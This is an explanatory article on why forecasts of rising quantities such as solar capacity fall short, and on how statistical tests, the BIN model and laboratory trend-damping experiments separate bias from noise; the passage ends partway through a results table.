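# Why expert forecasts fall short of quantities that keep rising, and whether the errors are bias or noise

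## What it means to forecast a rising series too low

Forecasters often predict that a quantity that has risen for years will level off or fall, and it keeps rising. Projections of solar power capacity are a well-known case, and critics have made similar complaints about forecasts of interest rates and of progress in artificial intelligence. Critics usually claim both that the forecasts were too low, which anyone can check against the record, and that the forecasters were biased, meaning that something in their method or judgment pushed the forecasts down and would do so again. Low forecasts do not by themselves show bias, because a sound forecast can also miss low, even several times in a row.

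### Three low forecasts of one series

A time series is a run of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals. Suppose a country installs 50 units of solar panels in one year, then 60, 70, 80 and 90 over the next four. The level of the series is now 90 and its five-year average is 70. One forecaster expects installations to fall back towards 70, closing half the remaining gap each year. Another expects them to stay at 90. A third expects growth to continue, but at 5 units a year instead of 10. Installations then keep rising by 10 a year, so all three forecasts are too low.

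| Years ahead | Outcome | Fall towards the average | No change | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 110 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 72.5 | 90 | 105 |

Forecast error here is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. All nine errors are positive, and they grow with the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. The no-change forecaster's error is 10 after one year and 30 after three.

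Only the forecast of a fall towards 70 is mean reversion, though people often use the term for all of these forecasts. Mean reversion is the tendency of a series to return towards its long-run average. The forecast of 90 is a no-change forecast. The forecast of slower growth is trend damping, which means forecasting a trend less steep than the one in the data, with no return to an average. The psychologists Harvey and Reimers (2013) distinguish trend damping from mean reversion in *Trend Damping*. The distinction matters because the same person can expect too much slowing and too little mean reversion. When people extend a plotted series by eye, they damp its trend, but they also move their forecasts from the last data point towards the series average by less than they should.

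Whether a forecast damps a trend depends partly on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The example series grows by a steady 10 a year, but its percentage growth falls from 20% in the first year to 12.5% in the last. A forecaster who projects the average growth rate of about 16% would predict 104 for next year and would regard a forecast of 100 as damped. If a series compounds, extending a straight line through its recent values means forecasting slower percentage growth.

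### Which forecast was the right one to make

Each of the three low forecasts could have been sensible at the time, depending on the process behind the numbers. Statisticians use a few simple models to explain how that process matters.

In a mean-reverting series, the best forecast starts from the latest value and moves towards the average. Notes on time series from Lancaster University show that in the simplest such model, the gap between the forecast and the average shrinks geometrically. If the latest value is 90, the average is 70 and the gap halves each year, the forecast for next year is 70 + 0.5 × (90 − 70) = 80, followed by 75 and then 72.5, which are the first forecaster's numbers. If the true process had this form, these would have been the best forecasts available, and the later rise would have surprised any competent person.

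A random walk has no average to return to. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) describes a variable that takes a random step from its previous value in each period, with every step independent of the others and drawn from the same distribution. If the steps average zero, the best forecast at every horizon is the latest value, here 90. The forecaster still expects the series to move, but has no reason to lean either way because a move up and a move down are equally likely.

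If the steps do not average zero, the random walk has drift, which is the average change per period. The best forecast is then the latest value plus the drift times the number of periods ahead. Nau estimates the drift by subtracting the first value from the last and dividing by the number of steps, which gives (90 − 50) / 4 = 10 in the example. The resulting forecasts are 100, 110 and 120, which match the actual values.

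The same result holds for ARIMA models, a standard family of time-series models that includes all of these. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains that if a model of the levels has a constant term, its long-run forecasts go to the mean of the data. A model of the changes forecasts a flat line without a constant and a straight slope with one. Two early decisions, whether to model levels or changes and whether to include a constant, therefore largely determine whether the long-run forecast falls, flattens or rises.

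The data often cannot settle those decisions. Nau analyzes the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009, a series of 2,669 observations with a net upward trend that is easy to see on a chart. The average daily change was 0.0000887, and its standard error was 0.000149, nearly twice as large. The drift was therefore statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Nau forecasts no change.

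His other example is the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009, which rose by an average of about 0.57% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. The standard error of that average is about 0.16 percentage points over all 714 months, which leaves little doubt that the drift was positive. Over a typical five years it would be about 0.54 points, almost as large as the drift. An analyst with five years of data could not have told this series from one with no drift.

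A no-change forecast can be good for the next month but poor for the next decade, because drift accumulates faster than random movement. Drift grows in proportion to the number of periods, while random steps partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of that number. On the S&P figures, random movement over one month is about seven times as large as the drift, so a forecaster who leaves out the drift loses almost no accuracy. The two are equal after roughly four and a half years, and beyond that the drift is larger.

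Forecasting no change for a series that has a stable long-run average is a mistake, but it produces less bias than one might expect. Lunsford and West (2023) study such forecasts in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*. The forecasts tend to be too high when the series is above its average and too low when it is below, so the errors roughly cancel over a long record. They do not cancel when a series drifts upward, because the no-change forecast is then too low each period, on average by the amount of the drift.

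None of these models allows for growth that reaches a limit. Harvey and Reimers point out that animal populations, tumours and the spread of technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, which is indistinguishable from exponential growth at first and later levels off. They also cite comparisons on 1,001 and later 3,003 real series in which damping the trend improved statistical forecasts at longer horizons. A forecaster who damps every trend a little may therefore do well across many series and still forecast too low on the few that keep climbing.

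### Bias, outcome noise and judgment noise

Bias is the average error over many comparable forecasts. Noise is the variation around that average, and it has two sources. Outcome noise is unpredictable movement in the outcome, such as a sudden change in the price of silicon, and it affects every forecaster of that outcome alike. Judgment noise is scatter among the forecasts that reflects neither information nor a shared bias.

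Total error is usually measured by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his work on cognitive bias, explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. He calls this equation "completely trivial" and extremely important.

The mean squared error of a panel's forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. Suppose that next year's outcome is 100 and that half of the forecasters say 85 and half say 95. Their average is 90, which misses by 10, and their standard deviation is 5. The individual errors are 15 and 5, so the mean squared error is (225 + 25)/2 = 125, which equals 10² + 5². This is true for any set of forecasts because each error is the average miss plus that forecaster's deviation from the average.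 The deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the errors are squared and averaged.

For a single outcome, though, the 100 in this sum is the squared miss of the average forecast, which we can call squared bias only if we assume that the outcome contained no surprise. The miss of 10 is the distance from the average forecast to the value that a perfect reading of the evidence would have given, plus any unpredictable movement afterwards. The evidence may have supported 100, in which case the panel was biased by 10, or it may have supported 90, in which case the panel read it correctly and luck added 10.

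*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) gives the corresponding equation for one forecaster, in which expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared bias of the forecast. With several forecasters, the variance of their judgment noise is added, provided that this noise is unrelated to the surprises in the outcome. If a panel has no bias, its individual forecasts scatter with a standard deviation of 5, and the yearly surprises in the series have a standard deviation of 10, then its expected mean squared error is 100 + 0 + 25, again 125. The total alone cannot distinguish this panel from one with the same scatter, a bias of 10 and a perfectly predictable outcome.

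Adding more forecasters does not reduce the noise in the outcome. A hundred independent opinions would give a precise estimate of the panel's average, but the consensus for any one year would still be subject to that year's random surprise. If these surprises are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, an unbiased consensus will be at least 10 too low in about one year in six.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a team at a shooting arcade whose five shots all land in the same place, away from the target. An observer who saw all five would bet on the sixth landing there too, but a single shot would not justify that bet. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, say that separating noise from bias in probability forecasts of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". Kahneman, however, says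 in the interview that people can recognise bias in a single decision, and gives the example of an employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman. In that example, the observer already knows the reason for the decision. A forecast of 90 comes without a reason, so an observer needs a record of many forecasts to infer one.

Some of the disagreement within a panel may reflect information. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster with no other information should say 0.25. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 or 0.5, so those forecasts vary from round to round with that result. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and says 0.36. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 0 or 0.5, but this variation is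 noise because it has no connection with the outcome. In the solar example, the forecasters who said 95 may have known about a new factory. The 25 in the sum is judgment noise only to the extent that they had no such information.

An organisation can measure judgment noise, unlike bias, without waiting for outcomes. Kahneman describes "noise audits", in which people who do the same job separately judge the same realistic case. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found a difference of roughly 55%. Such an audit cannot show whether the underwriters' judgments were too high or too low as a group.

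A forecaster can also have good reason to be biased. *Forecasting with Feedback* considers a forecaster whose forecast influences the outcome. The forecaster may accept a systematic error and respond too weakly to the evidence, because this makes the outcome less volatile and lowers the total squared error.

### The selection problem

A longer record helps with the difficulty of single outcomes if someone chose the series in advance. Ten low forecasts in a row are then usually strong evidence of bias, but they are weaker evidence if someone chose the series because it rose.

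Suppose 1,000 series each go up or down by one unit every year on the toss of a fair coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of rising ten years running, so on average about one will, and about eleven will rise in at least nine of the ten years. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so the best available forecast for every series in every year is no change. For a series that rose all ten years, that forecast was too low by one unit every year, as it would be under pure bias. Across all 1,000 series, the errors average out to roughly zero.

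Researchers do not choose which real series to study at random. Solar power and artificial intelligence attract attention largely because they grew, while researchers have little reason to revisit old forecasts for a technology that stalled as experts expected.

Statisticians have studied the general form of this problem in forecasts of crises, storms and other extremes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes in which one third of the variance was predictable. Their "perfect" forecaster forecast exactly the predictable part of each outcome, and their "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. When the researchers kept only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

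The reversal happens because very high outcomes tend to combine a high predictable part with a lot of upward luck, which a forecaster cannot predict. When the outcome in this simulation was 2, the perfect forecaster had predicted about 0.67 on average. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* argues, from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts, that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment, because people who habitually make extreme forecasts are the most likely to have predicted it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds recent comparisons of weather models that still score only the extremes.

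*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the predicted value, never by the outcome. For example, one would collect every occasion on which a forecaster predicted about 90, including those where the series later fell, and compare 90 with the average outcome. An unbiased forecaster passes this check on average, no matter how many individual series rose far above the forecast.

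That requires a broad collection of forecasts, which many subjects lack. Where only one rising series is available, the most useful evidence comes from the years after it was selected, and formal tests can then be used to judge how strong the evidence from a run of errors is. In the coin-toss example, the no-change forecast for the one series that kept rising is as likely to be too high as too low in year eleven. If it were too low for another five years, the errors would be hard to attribute to chance, which would produce such a run only 1 time in 32. That probability applies because nobody picked the series for what happened in those years.

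## Statistical tests that separate bias from noise

Economists have tested professional forecasts for bias since the 1960s, mostly with four regressions. Each fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes, and the analyst compares that line with the one sound forecasts would produce. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) set out all four and the two assumptions behind them: forecasters try to minimise their average squared error, and they know the true process generating the data. A forecaster who meets both conditions reports the mean of the possible outcomes given the evidence, so nothing they knew at the time can predict the error.

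In the equations below, y is the outcome, F is the forecast, e is the error y − F, and u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b.

### The mean error

The simplest test has an intercept and no slope:

e = a + u

The estimate of a is the average error, and a sound forecast implies a = 0. To judge whether the average error could be due to chance, the analyst computes a t-value by dividing it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. By convention, a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as evidence of bias, because chance alone produces a value that large only about one time in twenty.

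Suppose that a series gains 5 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a forecaster predicts no change every year. The true mean error is 5. If the errors are independent from year to year, the standard error after n years is 10/√n, so the t-value should be about √n/2, which reaches 2 after 16 years. Even then, the test detects the bias only about half the time, because the average gain over any particular 16 years is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the bias requires a little over 30 years of data. A forecaster who passes the test after ten years may therefore still be biased, because the record is too short to show it reliably.

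Testing longer forecasts does not reveal bias sooner. Over five years the same no-change forecaster misses by 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 × √5, or about 22.4, so the bias is larger relative to the noise. But 20 years contain only four separate five-year periods, so the t-value is 25/(22.4/√4), or about 2.2, the same as for 20 one-year forecasts. The conventional cut-off also rises from about 2 to about 3.2, because four errors give a poor estimate of their own standard deviation.

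### Overlapping forecasts and autocorrelated errors

Agencies that publish five-year forecasts usually publish them every year, so after 20 years there are 20 errors to analyse, but these are not independent because the forecast periods overlap. A forecast made at the end of 2010 covers 2011 to 2015 and the next one covers 2012 to 2016, so surprises in the four shared years affect both errors. In the example, the correlation between successive errors is 0.8, and it falls by 0.2 for each further year between the forecasts. Ignoring the overlap would give a t-value of about 5. Because of the overlap, the 20 errors carry about as much information on the mean as 4.3 independent ones, which reduces the t-value to about 2.3.

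Eva and Winkler (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* why forecasts with overlapping periods have correlated errors even if the forecasts are rational. The error of a long forecast is the sum of the revisions that a rational forecaster would make as news arrives before the outcome, and overlapping forecasts share some of that news. Five low five-year forecasts in a row may therefore come from a single surprise in the one year that all five cover.

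The second test avoids this by using only forecasts whose periods do not overlap:

e = a + b × (previous error) + u

A sound forecast implies a = 0 and b = 0, since the forecaster already knew the previous error and could have corrected for it. A positive b means that unusually low forecasts tend to follow one another. That would happen if growth sped up and the forecaster took several periods to notice.

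A constant bias does not affect the slope, b. The no-change forecaster's error each year is 5 plus a surprise that does not help predict the next year's, so the slope is zero and the whole bias appears in the intercept. A long run of low forecasts is therefore a different finding from positive autocorrelation, though critics of forecasters sometimes treat them as the same. The test also needs a lot of data. Twenty years of five-year forecasts give only four separate errors, which make three pairs, too few to estimate a slope usefully.

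### Why a large panel does not replace a long record

Surveys often collect forecasts from dozens of experts, which makes the sample look much larger than it is. Every expert's error includes the same outcome noise. If the rest of each error is independent of the others, then

variance of the group's mean error = shared variance + individual variance / number of forecasters

If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 100, the average error of 80 forecasters has a variance of 100 + 100/80 = 101.25. An analyst who treated the 80 errors as independent would instead calculate 200/80 = 2.5. Suppose the panel's average forecast is too low by 5 in some year. That miss is about half a standard deviation, but the analyst would calculate it as more than three, which would look like overwhelming evidence of bias.

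By the same formula, if every member of a panel has a bias of 5, a single forecaster's errors should reach a t-value of 2 after 32 years, and the average of 80 forecasters should reach it after 16.2. Even an infinitely large panel would need 16. Forecasts of many different series can reach it sooner, but only to the extent that the surprises differ between series. A fall in the price of solar panels affects installations in every country at once, so forecasts for thirty countries provide fewer than thirty independent tests.

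### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that also uses the variation in the forecasts:

y = a + b × F + u

If a forecast is sound, a = 0 and b = 1, so the outcome rises by one unit on average when the forecast rises by one unit. Forecasts vary more than the outcomes justify if b is below 1, and too little if b is above 1.

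Forecasts can pass the mean-error test and fail the slope test. Farmer and colleagues examined the growth forecasts that the US Congressional Budget Office made between 1976 and 2019. They could not distinguish the mean error from zero at any horizon from one to five years. But the slope fell from 0.94 for forecasts one year ahead to 0.03 at three years and −0.42 at four. When the office forecast unusually high growth four years ahead, growth tended to be slightly lower than usual, so the variation in its long-range forecasts was no use for predicting growth.

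*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983), an early application to a rising series, tested a large collection of quarterly survey forecasts made since 1968. The inflation forecasts did badly on the joint test of a zero intercept and a slope of 1, while forecasts of several other variables did much better. Forecasters strongly tended to underestimate inflation, which mostly rose in those years.

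The test can mislead when it is run on the levels of a trending series. Suppose outcomes are 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a forecaster who predicts only half of each year's growth says 55, 65, 75 and 85. The fitted line is outcome = 5 + 1 × forecast, with a perfect slope, because both series rise together. Comparing forecast changes with actual changes works better. If actual growth alternates between 10 and 20 a year and the forecaster predicts half, the forecast changes are 5 and 10, and the slope is 2 rather than 1.

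The second problem is judgment noise, which lowers the slope. Suppose a forecaster's growth estimates are right on average, their justified variation has a variance of 100, and random scatter adds 25. The slope is then 100/125 = 0.8, and the forecaster fails the test without any bias. Noise can also hide damping. If the forecaster halves every justified change and then adds the same scatter, the slope is (0.5 × 100)/(0.25 × 100 + 25), which is 1. Averaging over a large panel would remove the scatter and raise the slope to 2. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a published slope was calculated from individual forecasts or the consensus.

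### Regressing errors on revisions

The fourth test needs two forecasts of the same outcome, made at different times. The difference between them is the forecaster's revision, and the analyst checks whether it predicts the error that remains:

e = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + u

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) developed the version of the test that fits the equation forecast error = a + b × forecast revision. A sound forecast implies a = 0 and b = 0, because the forecaster knows the revision and has already included all the news in the forecast.

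A positive slope means under-reaction. If an expert forecasts 90 for 2030, new evidence supports 100, and the expert moves only to 95, the revision is +5 and the forecast will still be too low by 5 on average. The slope is the remaining error divided by the revision, or 5/5 = 1. If the evidence instead supports 80 and the expert moves only to 85, the revision is −5 and the remaining error is −5 on average, so the slope is again 1. An expert who over-reacts to the evidence for 100 by moving to 105 has revised by +15 and will be too high by 5 on average, so the slope is −5/15 = −1/3.

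If the forecaster moves a fraction G of the way to the justified forecast, the revision is G times the news and the remaining error is (1 − G) times the news. The slope of the error on the revision is therefore (1 − G)/G. For the average US inflation forecast from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. That implies a G of about 0.45, so the consensus moved a little less than halfway. If forecasts adjust in this way, the old and new forecasts should predict the error with equal and opposite weights. The estimated weights were 1.24 for the new forecast and −1.27 for the old one.

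The slope does not identify the cause of the under-reaction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive it from two models. In one, some forecasters fail to update in each period, and in the other, all of them update but receive noisy information. They also show that a forecaster who knows the right answer but whose reputation suffers from changing a published forecast would produce the same equation, in which case the slope would measure the forecaster's reluctance to revise.

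The consensus can under-react to news, and so show a positive slope, even if every forecaster responds rationally. Suppose that news worth N arrives, but each forecaster sees N plus a private error that varies as much as the news itself. Each forecaster's best response is to revise by half of what they see. Their remaining error is then unrelated to their revision, because a large revision is as likely to reflect private error as real news. Averaging many forecasts cancels the private errors, so the consensus moves by half of N and remains half of N short. Its remaining error equals its revision, which gives a slope of 1.

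Evidence from individual forecasts is mixed. The economist Jeff Fuhrer studied individual responses to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of US consumers, and found significant under-reaction in all three. Expectations appeared to anchor to the long-run average or some other salient value. Farmer and colleagues cite other research in which individuals over-react when forecasting several economic variables. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters do not keep making the same systematic errors, so the size of the effect may also change over time.

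None of the slopes shows whether a forecaster has left out a steady drift. The table gives the results of all four tests when one-year forecasts predict no change in a series that drifts upward by 5 a year.

| Test | Equation | Sound forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | e = a + u | a = 0 | a = 5 |
| Autocorrelation | e = a + b × previous error + u | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 5, b = 0 |
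| Outcomes on forecasts | y = a + b × F + u | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 5, b = 1 |
| Errors on revisions | e = a + b × revision + u | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 5, b = 0 |

In the last row, the forecast for next year moves with this year's change, which doesn't predict how far next year's change will differ from 5. The slope is therefore zero, even though the forecast is too low by 5 on average. A study that reports only slopes would miss this bias. A constant bias appears only in the intercept, and estimating the intercept takes as many years of data as the mean-error test. Slopes become useful when growth changes and forecasters are slow to notice.

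### The BIN model

Forecasting tournaments produce records of many unrelated questions instead of one long series. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers built the BIN (bias, information and noise) model to analyse probability forecasts of such questions.

The model represents each event by the sum of all the signals, past and future, that push it towards happening or away from it. The event happens if the sum is above zero. Across many events, the sums follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the mean is set so that the share of positive sums matches the share of events that happen. If 20% of events happen, the mean is −0.84.

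Each forecaster forms a total too, from a sample of signals. Some of them are relevant to the event and some are not, although the forecaster cannot tell which. Three numbers then describe a group of forecasters:

- Bias is the mean of the forecasters' totals minus the mean of the true totals. A positive value means that their probabilities are too high.
- Information is the covariance between a forecaster's total and the true total. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing about the individual events to 1 for someone who knows everything.
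- Noise is the variance of a forecaster's total minus that covariance, in other words the variation that has nothing to do with the outcome.

The forecaster turns the total into a probability as if the total contained no bias and no noise. The probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Z is the forecaster's total, γ is the information and Φ is the normal distribution function. The model requires this assumption because forecasters who knew about their own bias and noise would correct for them, and their probabilities would look just like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information.

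With enough events, an analyst can separate bias, information and noise using only the stated probabilities and whether each event happened. Bias appears as probabilities that are too high or too low on average compared with how often the events happen. Information appears as higher probabilities for the events that do happen, and noise is the remaining variation in the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this by extending their coin example, in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses both land heads. One forecaster sees one of the two tosses and an unrelated toss, believes that these are the two that count, and so says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The average forecast is 0.25, which is correct, so there is no bias. The variance of the forecasts is 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome, 0.0625, is information, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

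The real data came from tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to Satopää and colleagues, the tournaments collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The analysis used yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days, with forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The researchers recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about one time in five. They compared groups of forecasters on 87 to 191 questions.

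| Group | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from each year, who worked together in teams the following year. The untrained group overestimated the chance of change, with a bias of 0.36. On the model's scale, a bias of this size would lead someone with no other information and no noise to say about 32% when the true frequency was 20%. The superforecasters' bias was small, and its 95% interval, from −0.30 to 0.12, included zero.

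The researchers also measured how much each component contributed to accuracy, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Relative to the untrained group's score, lower noise improved accuracy by 23.5%, lower bias by 15.0% and better information by 8.1%. Part of the noise result follows from selection, since a very noisy forecaster could hardly have reached the top 2%. The training experiment avoids this problem because the organisers assigned people to training at random. The training warned against common biases, but among people working alone it barely changed bias (0.45 with training, 0.46 without), while it reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70.

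These results do not show that noise is the main problem for every kind of forecast. The model assumes that events are independent. This was roughly true of the tournament, where forecasts of different events had an average correlation of 0.12, but Satopää and colleagues warn that macroeconomic forecasts may depend heavily on a common process. Successive forecasts of one rising series certainly do, and treating each year's forecast as a separate question would bring back the overlap problem.

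A consensus forecast can also have little noise and still be biased. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model to methods for combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If everyone on a panel expects a rising trend to flatten too soon, their average forecast will be too low.

### Whether pooling can hide a bias against trends

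The BIN model estimates one bias for a whole group across all questions, so biases in opposite directions can cancel. For example, one tournament question was whether the reported number of Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before April 2013, and another was whether Arctic sea ice would cover less area on 15 September 2014 than on the same day a year earlier. People who expect trends to stop would tend to forecast too few refugees and too much ice. An analyst who averaged those numerical errors might find no bias.

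Recoding questions so that "yes" means a change from the status quo solves part of the problem. If passing 250,000 refugees and losing more ice both count as change, a forecaster who doubts that trends will continue will give both a probability that is too low. But "yes" can also mean that a trend ends, such as a growing economy shrinking, and the same forecaster will give that a probability that is too high.

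Suppose the questions are split equally between two types, with a bias of −0.3 on one type and +0.3 on the other. The model estimates an average bias of zero and counts the variation between the types, which has a variance of 0.09, as noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the noise term may capture systematic effects the model leaves out. They consider this an implausible explanation for their main results, because noise fell under several different treatments and the method recovered the right values in simulations.

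A bias of this kind could therefore have gone unnoticed in the tournament. The tendency to overestimate change is not evidence against it, because most of the questions had little to do with trends. For example, whether China would seize a disputed shoal or Serbia would become a candidate for the European Union depended on particular decisions. A direct test would use only questions about trending series, recode "yes" to mean that the trend continues, and estimate the bias again. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent is to reverse the sign of the errors for falling series before averaging, so that errors from expecting too little movement are always positive.

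### When a sound forecaster fails the tests

A forecaster can read the evidence well and still fail the regression tests if neither of the tests' assumptions holds. The first assumption was that high and low misses of the same size are equally harmful. Suppose a planner loses three times as much per unit when a forecast is too high as when it is too low, and next year's outcome is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The forecast that minimizes the planner's expected loss is about 93.3, the value that the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below. The planner's forecasts will continue to be too low by 6.7 on average, and this will be detectable in a long enough record.

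This bias does not come from misjudgment, so pointing it out would not help the planner. A user who wants the mean can add 6.7 to the forecast.

Comparing errors on rising and falling series can help to distinguish asymmetric loss from doubt about trends, provided that the costs were the same in both cases. The planner forecasts too low on both, while someone who expects trends to flatten forecasts too low on rising series and too high on falling ones. How far the planner shades the forecast also depends on uncertainty, so if the standard deviation doubles to 20, the forecast is 13.5 below the mean, whether or not the series has a trend.

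A milder version of the problem arises when forecasters report the median of their distribution instead of the mean. If an outcome has a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 150, the median is 100 and the mean is 120. Repeated forecasts of 100 would be too low by 20 on average, although each correctly stated the median. This affects any growing quantity with a small chance of a very large rise, and forecasters often don't specify whether a published figure is the median or the mean.

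The assumption that forecasters know the true process is harder to defend, because in practice they have to learn it from the same data as everyone else. In the earlier series, which gains 5 a year with a standard deviation of 10, a forecaster might reasonably begin by believing that the drift is probably between −5 and 5, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Under Bayes' rule, that belief carries the same weight as four years of data. The first forecast is too low by 5 on average. After four years of data the expected shortfall is 2.5, and after sixteen it is still 1. The average shortfall over the first sixteen forecasts is about 2.1.

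This forecaster did nothing wrong. If the forecaster's starting belief matches the actual range of series, the errors average to zero across rising and falling series, and the apparent bias comes from looking only at a rising one. In this simple case the errors fade within a couple of decades, but Farmer and colleagues show that learning can take much longer in more realistic models, such as one of US Treasury bill rates.

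Eva and Winkler raise a related objection to the whole literature, which is that an analyst who fits a regression to 40 years of errors uses data that no forecaster had at the start. They argue that forecasts were irrational only if someone could have improved them at the time. To check, they estimated each proposed bias from the first 40 periods of a survey and used the estimate to correct the next forecast. They repeated this through the rest of the record, adding each new outcome as it arrived. Most of the corrections failed to improve the forecasts, and many made them worse.

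This test is demanding, and Eva and Winkler accept that it has less power than the usual tests when a bias is stable. It would not detect bias in someone who underestimated growth for 15 years and then stopped, although the early forecasts might still have been poor. But it is more relevant to someone deciding whether to adjust a current forecast, because a bias that comes and goes can't be reliably corrected. The test did detect a few patterns, including the mean bias in professional forecasts of interest rates.

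## Laboratory experiments: how people extend a plotted trend

A test can find bias in real forecasts only when the record is long, because nobody knows what the best forecast would have been. Psychologists avoid this problem by making up the series. They scatter points around a trend line of known shape, ask people to continue the series, and compare the answers with the line, which removes the outcome noise. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the judgment noise. The remaining error is bias, provided that the right forecast is for the trend to continue unchanged.

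In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) tested 350 MBA students with 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation. The students' forecasts lay below upward trend lines and above downward ones, a pattern called trend damping. Trend affected their forecasts differently from those of a simple regression, but randomness affected both in much the same way. But the students took too little account of randomness when they set confidence intervals.

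### Three explanations of trend damping

The usual explanation was under-adjustment, meaning that people start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. If a series ends at 90 and has been rising by 10 a year, they might add only 6. This would be an example of anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut that Kahneman and fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1974.

Harvey and Reimers tested under-adjustment against two alternatives, one of which is a context effect. Earlier experiments typically mixed rising and falling series, so the average trend a participant saw was flatter than most of the individual trends. If people moved every forecast part of the way towards that average, they would forecast too low on rising series and too high on falling ones. Damping would then result from the experimenter's choice of series.

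The other alternative is adaptation. People may have learned outside the laboratory that growth usually slows, and they may forecast accordingly. A simple model of such growth is the logistic curve, in which a quantity y approaches a ceiling K:

growth per period = r × y × (1 − y/K)

If r is 40% and the ceiling is 1,000, y grows by 39.6% per period at a level of 10, 36% at 100 and 20% at 500. The early data show little sign of the ceiling, which is also a problem when fitting S-shaped curves to AI data. But someone who has seen many such curves has good reason to expect growth to slow at some point.

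The explanations make different predictions for trends that are shallow or already slowing. Someone who under-adjusts always forecasts between a flat line and the trend line. Someone drawn towards a typical trend, whether they learned it during the experiment or before, will forecast above the trend line when the trend is less steep than the typical one. Harvey and Reimers call this anti-damping and say nobody had demonstrated it before.

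### Forecasts above the trend line

In the first experiment, participants played an adviser to a company and saw graphs of its sales over 50 periods. They clicked on the graph to forecast the next eight, then saw the outcomes and a score. Each person did this 20 times. The researchers received 793 data sets online and analysed 662, after removing repeat participants and people who had made extreme forecasts.

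The trend lines followed the formula y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k, where y is the height on the screen in pixels and x is the period. Growth slows if k is below 1, is steady if k is 1, and speeds up if k is above 1. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 10 pixels. One group saw slowing, straight and accelerating lines, with k from 0.2 to 2, while the other saw only accelerating lines, with k from 1.25 to 2.25.

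Both groups damped the lines with k of 1.5 or more. On the slowing lines, with k of 0.2 and 0.4, people forecast above the trend, and the gap widened with the horizon. Both errors were larger when the series contained more noise. Forecasts also depended on which other series people had seen. Both groups saw two of the same accelerating lines, and the group that saw only accelerating lines forecast higher values for them. The F-tests in the paper imply a difference of about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

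The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants, in case those in the first had not tried hard enough. Harvey and Reimers recruited 299 British members of a reward scheme, of whom 243 remained after exclusions. Each recruit received about a dollar's worth of points, with bonuses offered for accuracy. One group saw five shallow lines and the other saw five steep ones, with two lines common to both. The table gives the average slope of their forecasts, in pixels per period.

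| Actual slope | Shallow set, low noise | Shallow set, high noise | Steep set, low noise | Steep set, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
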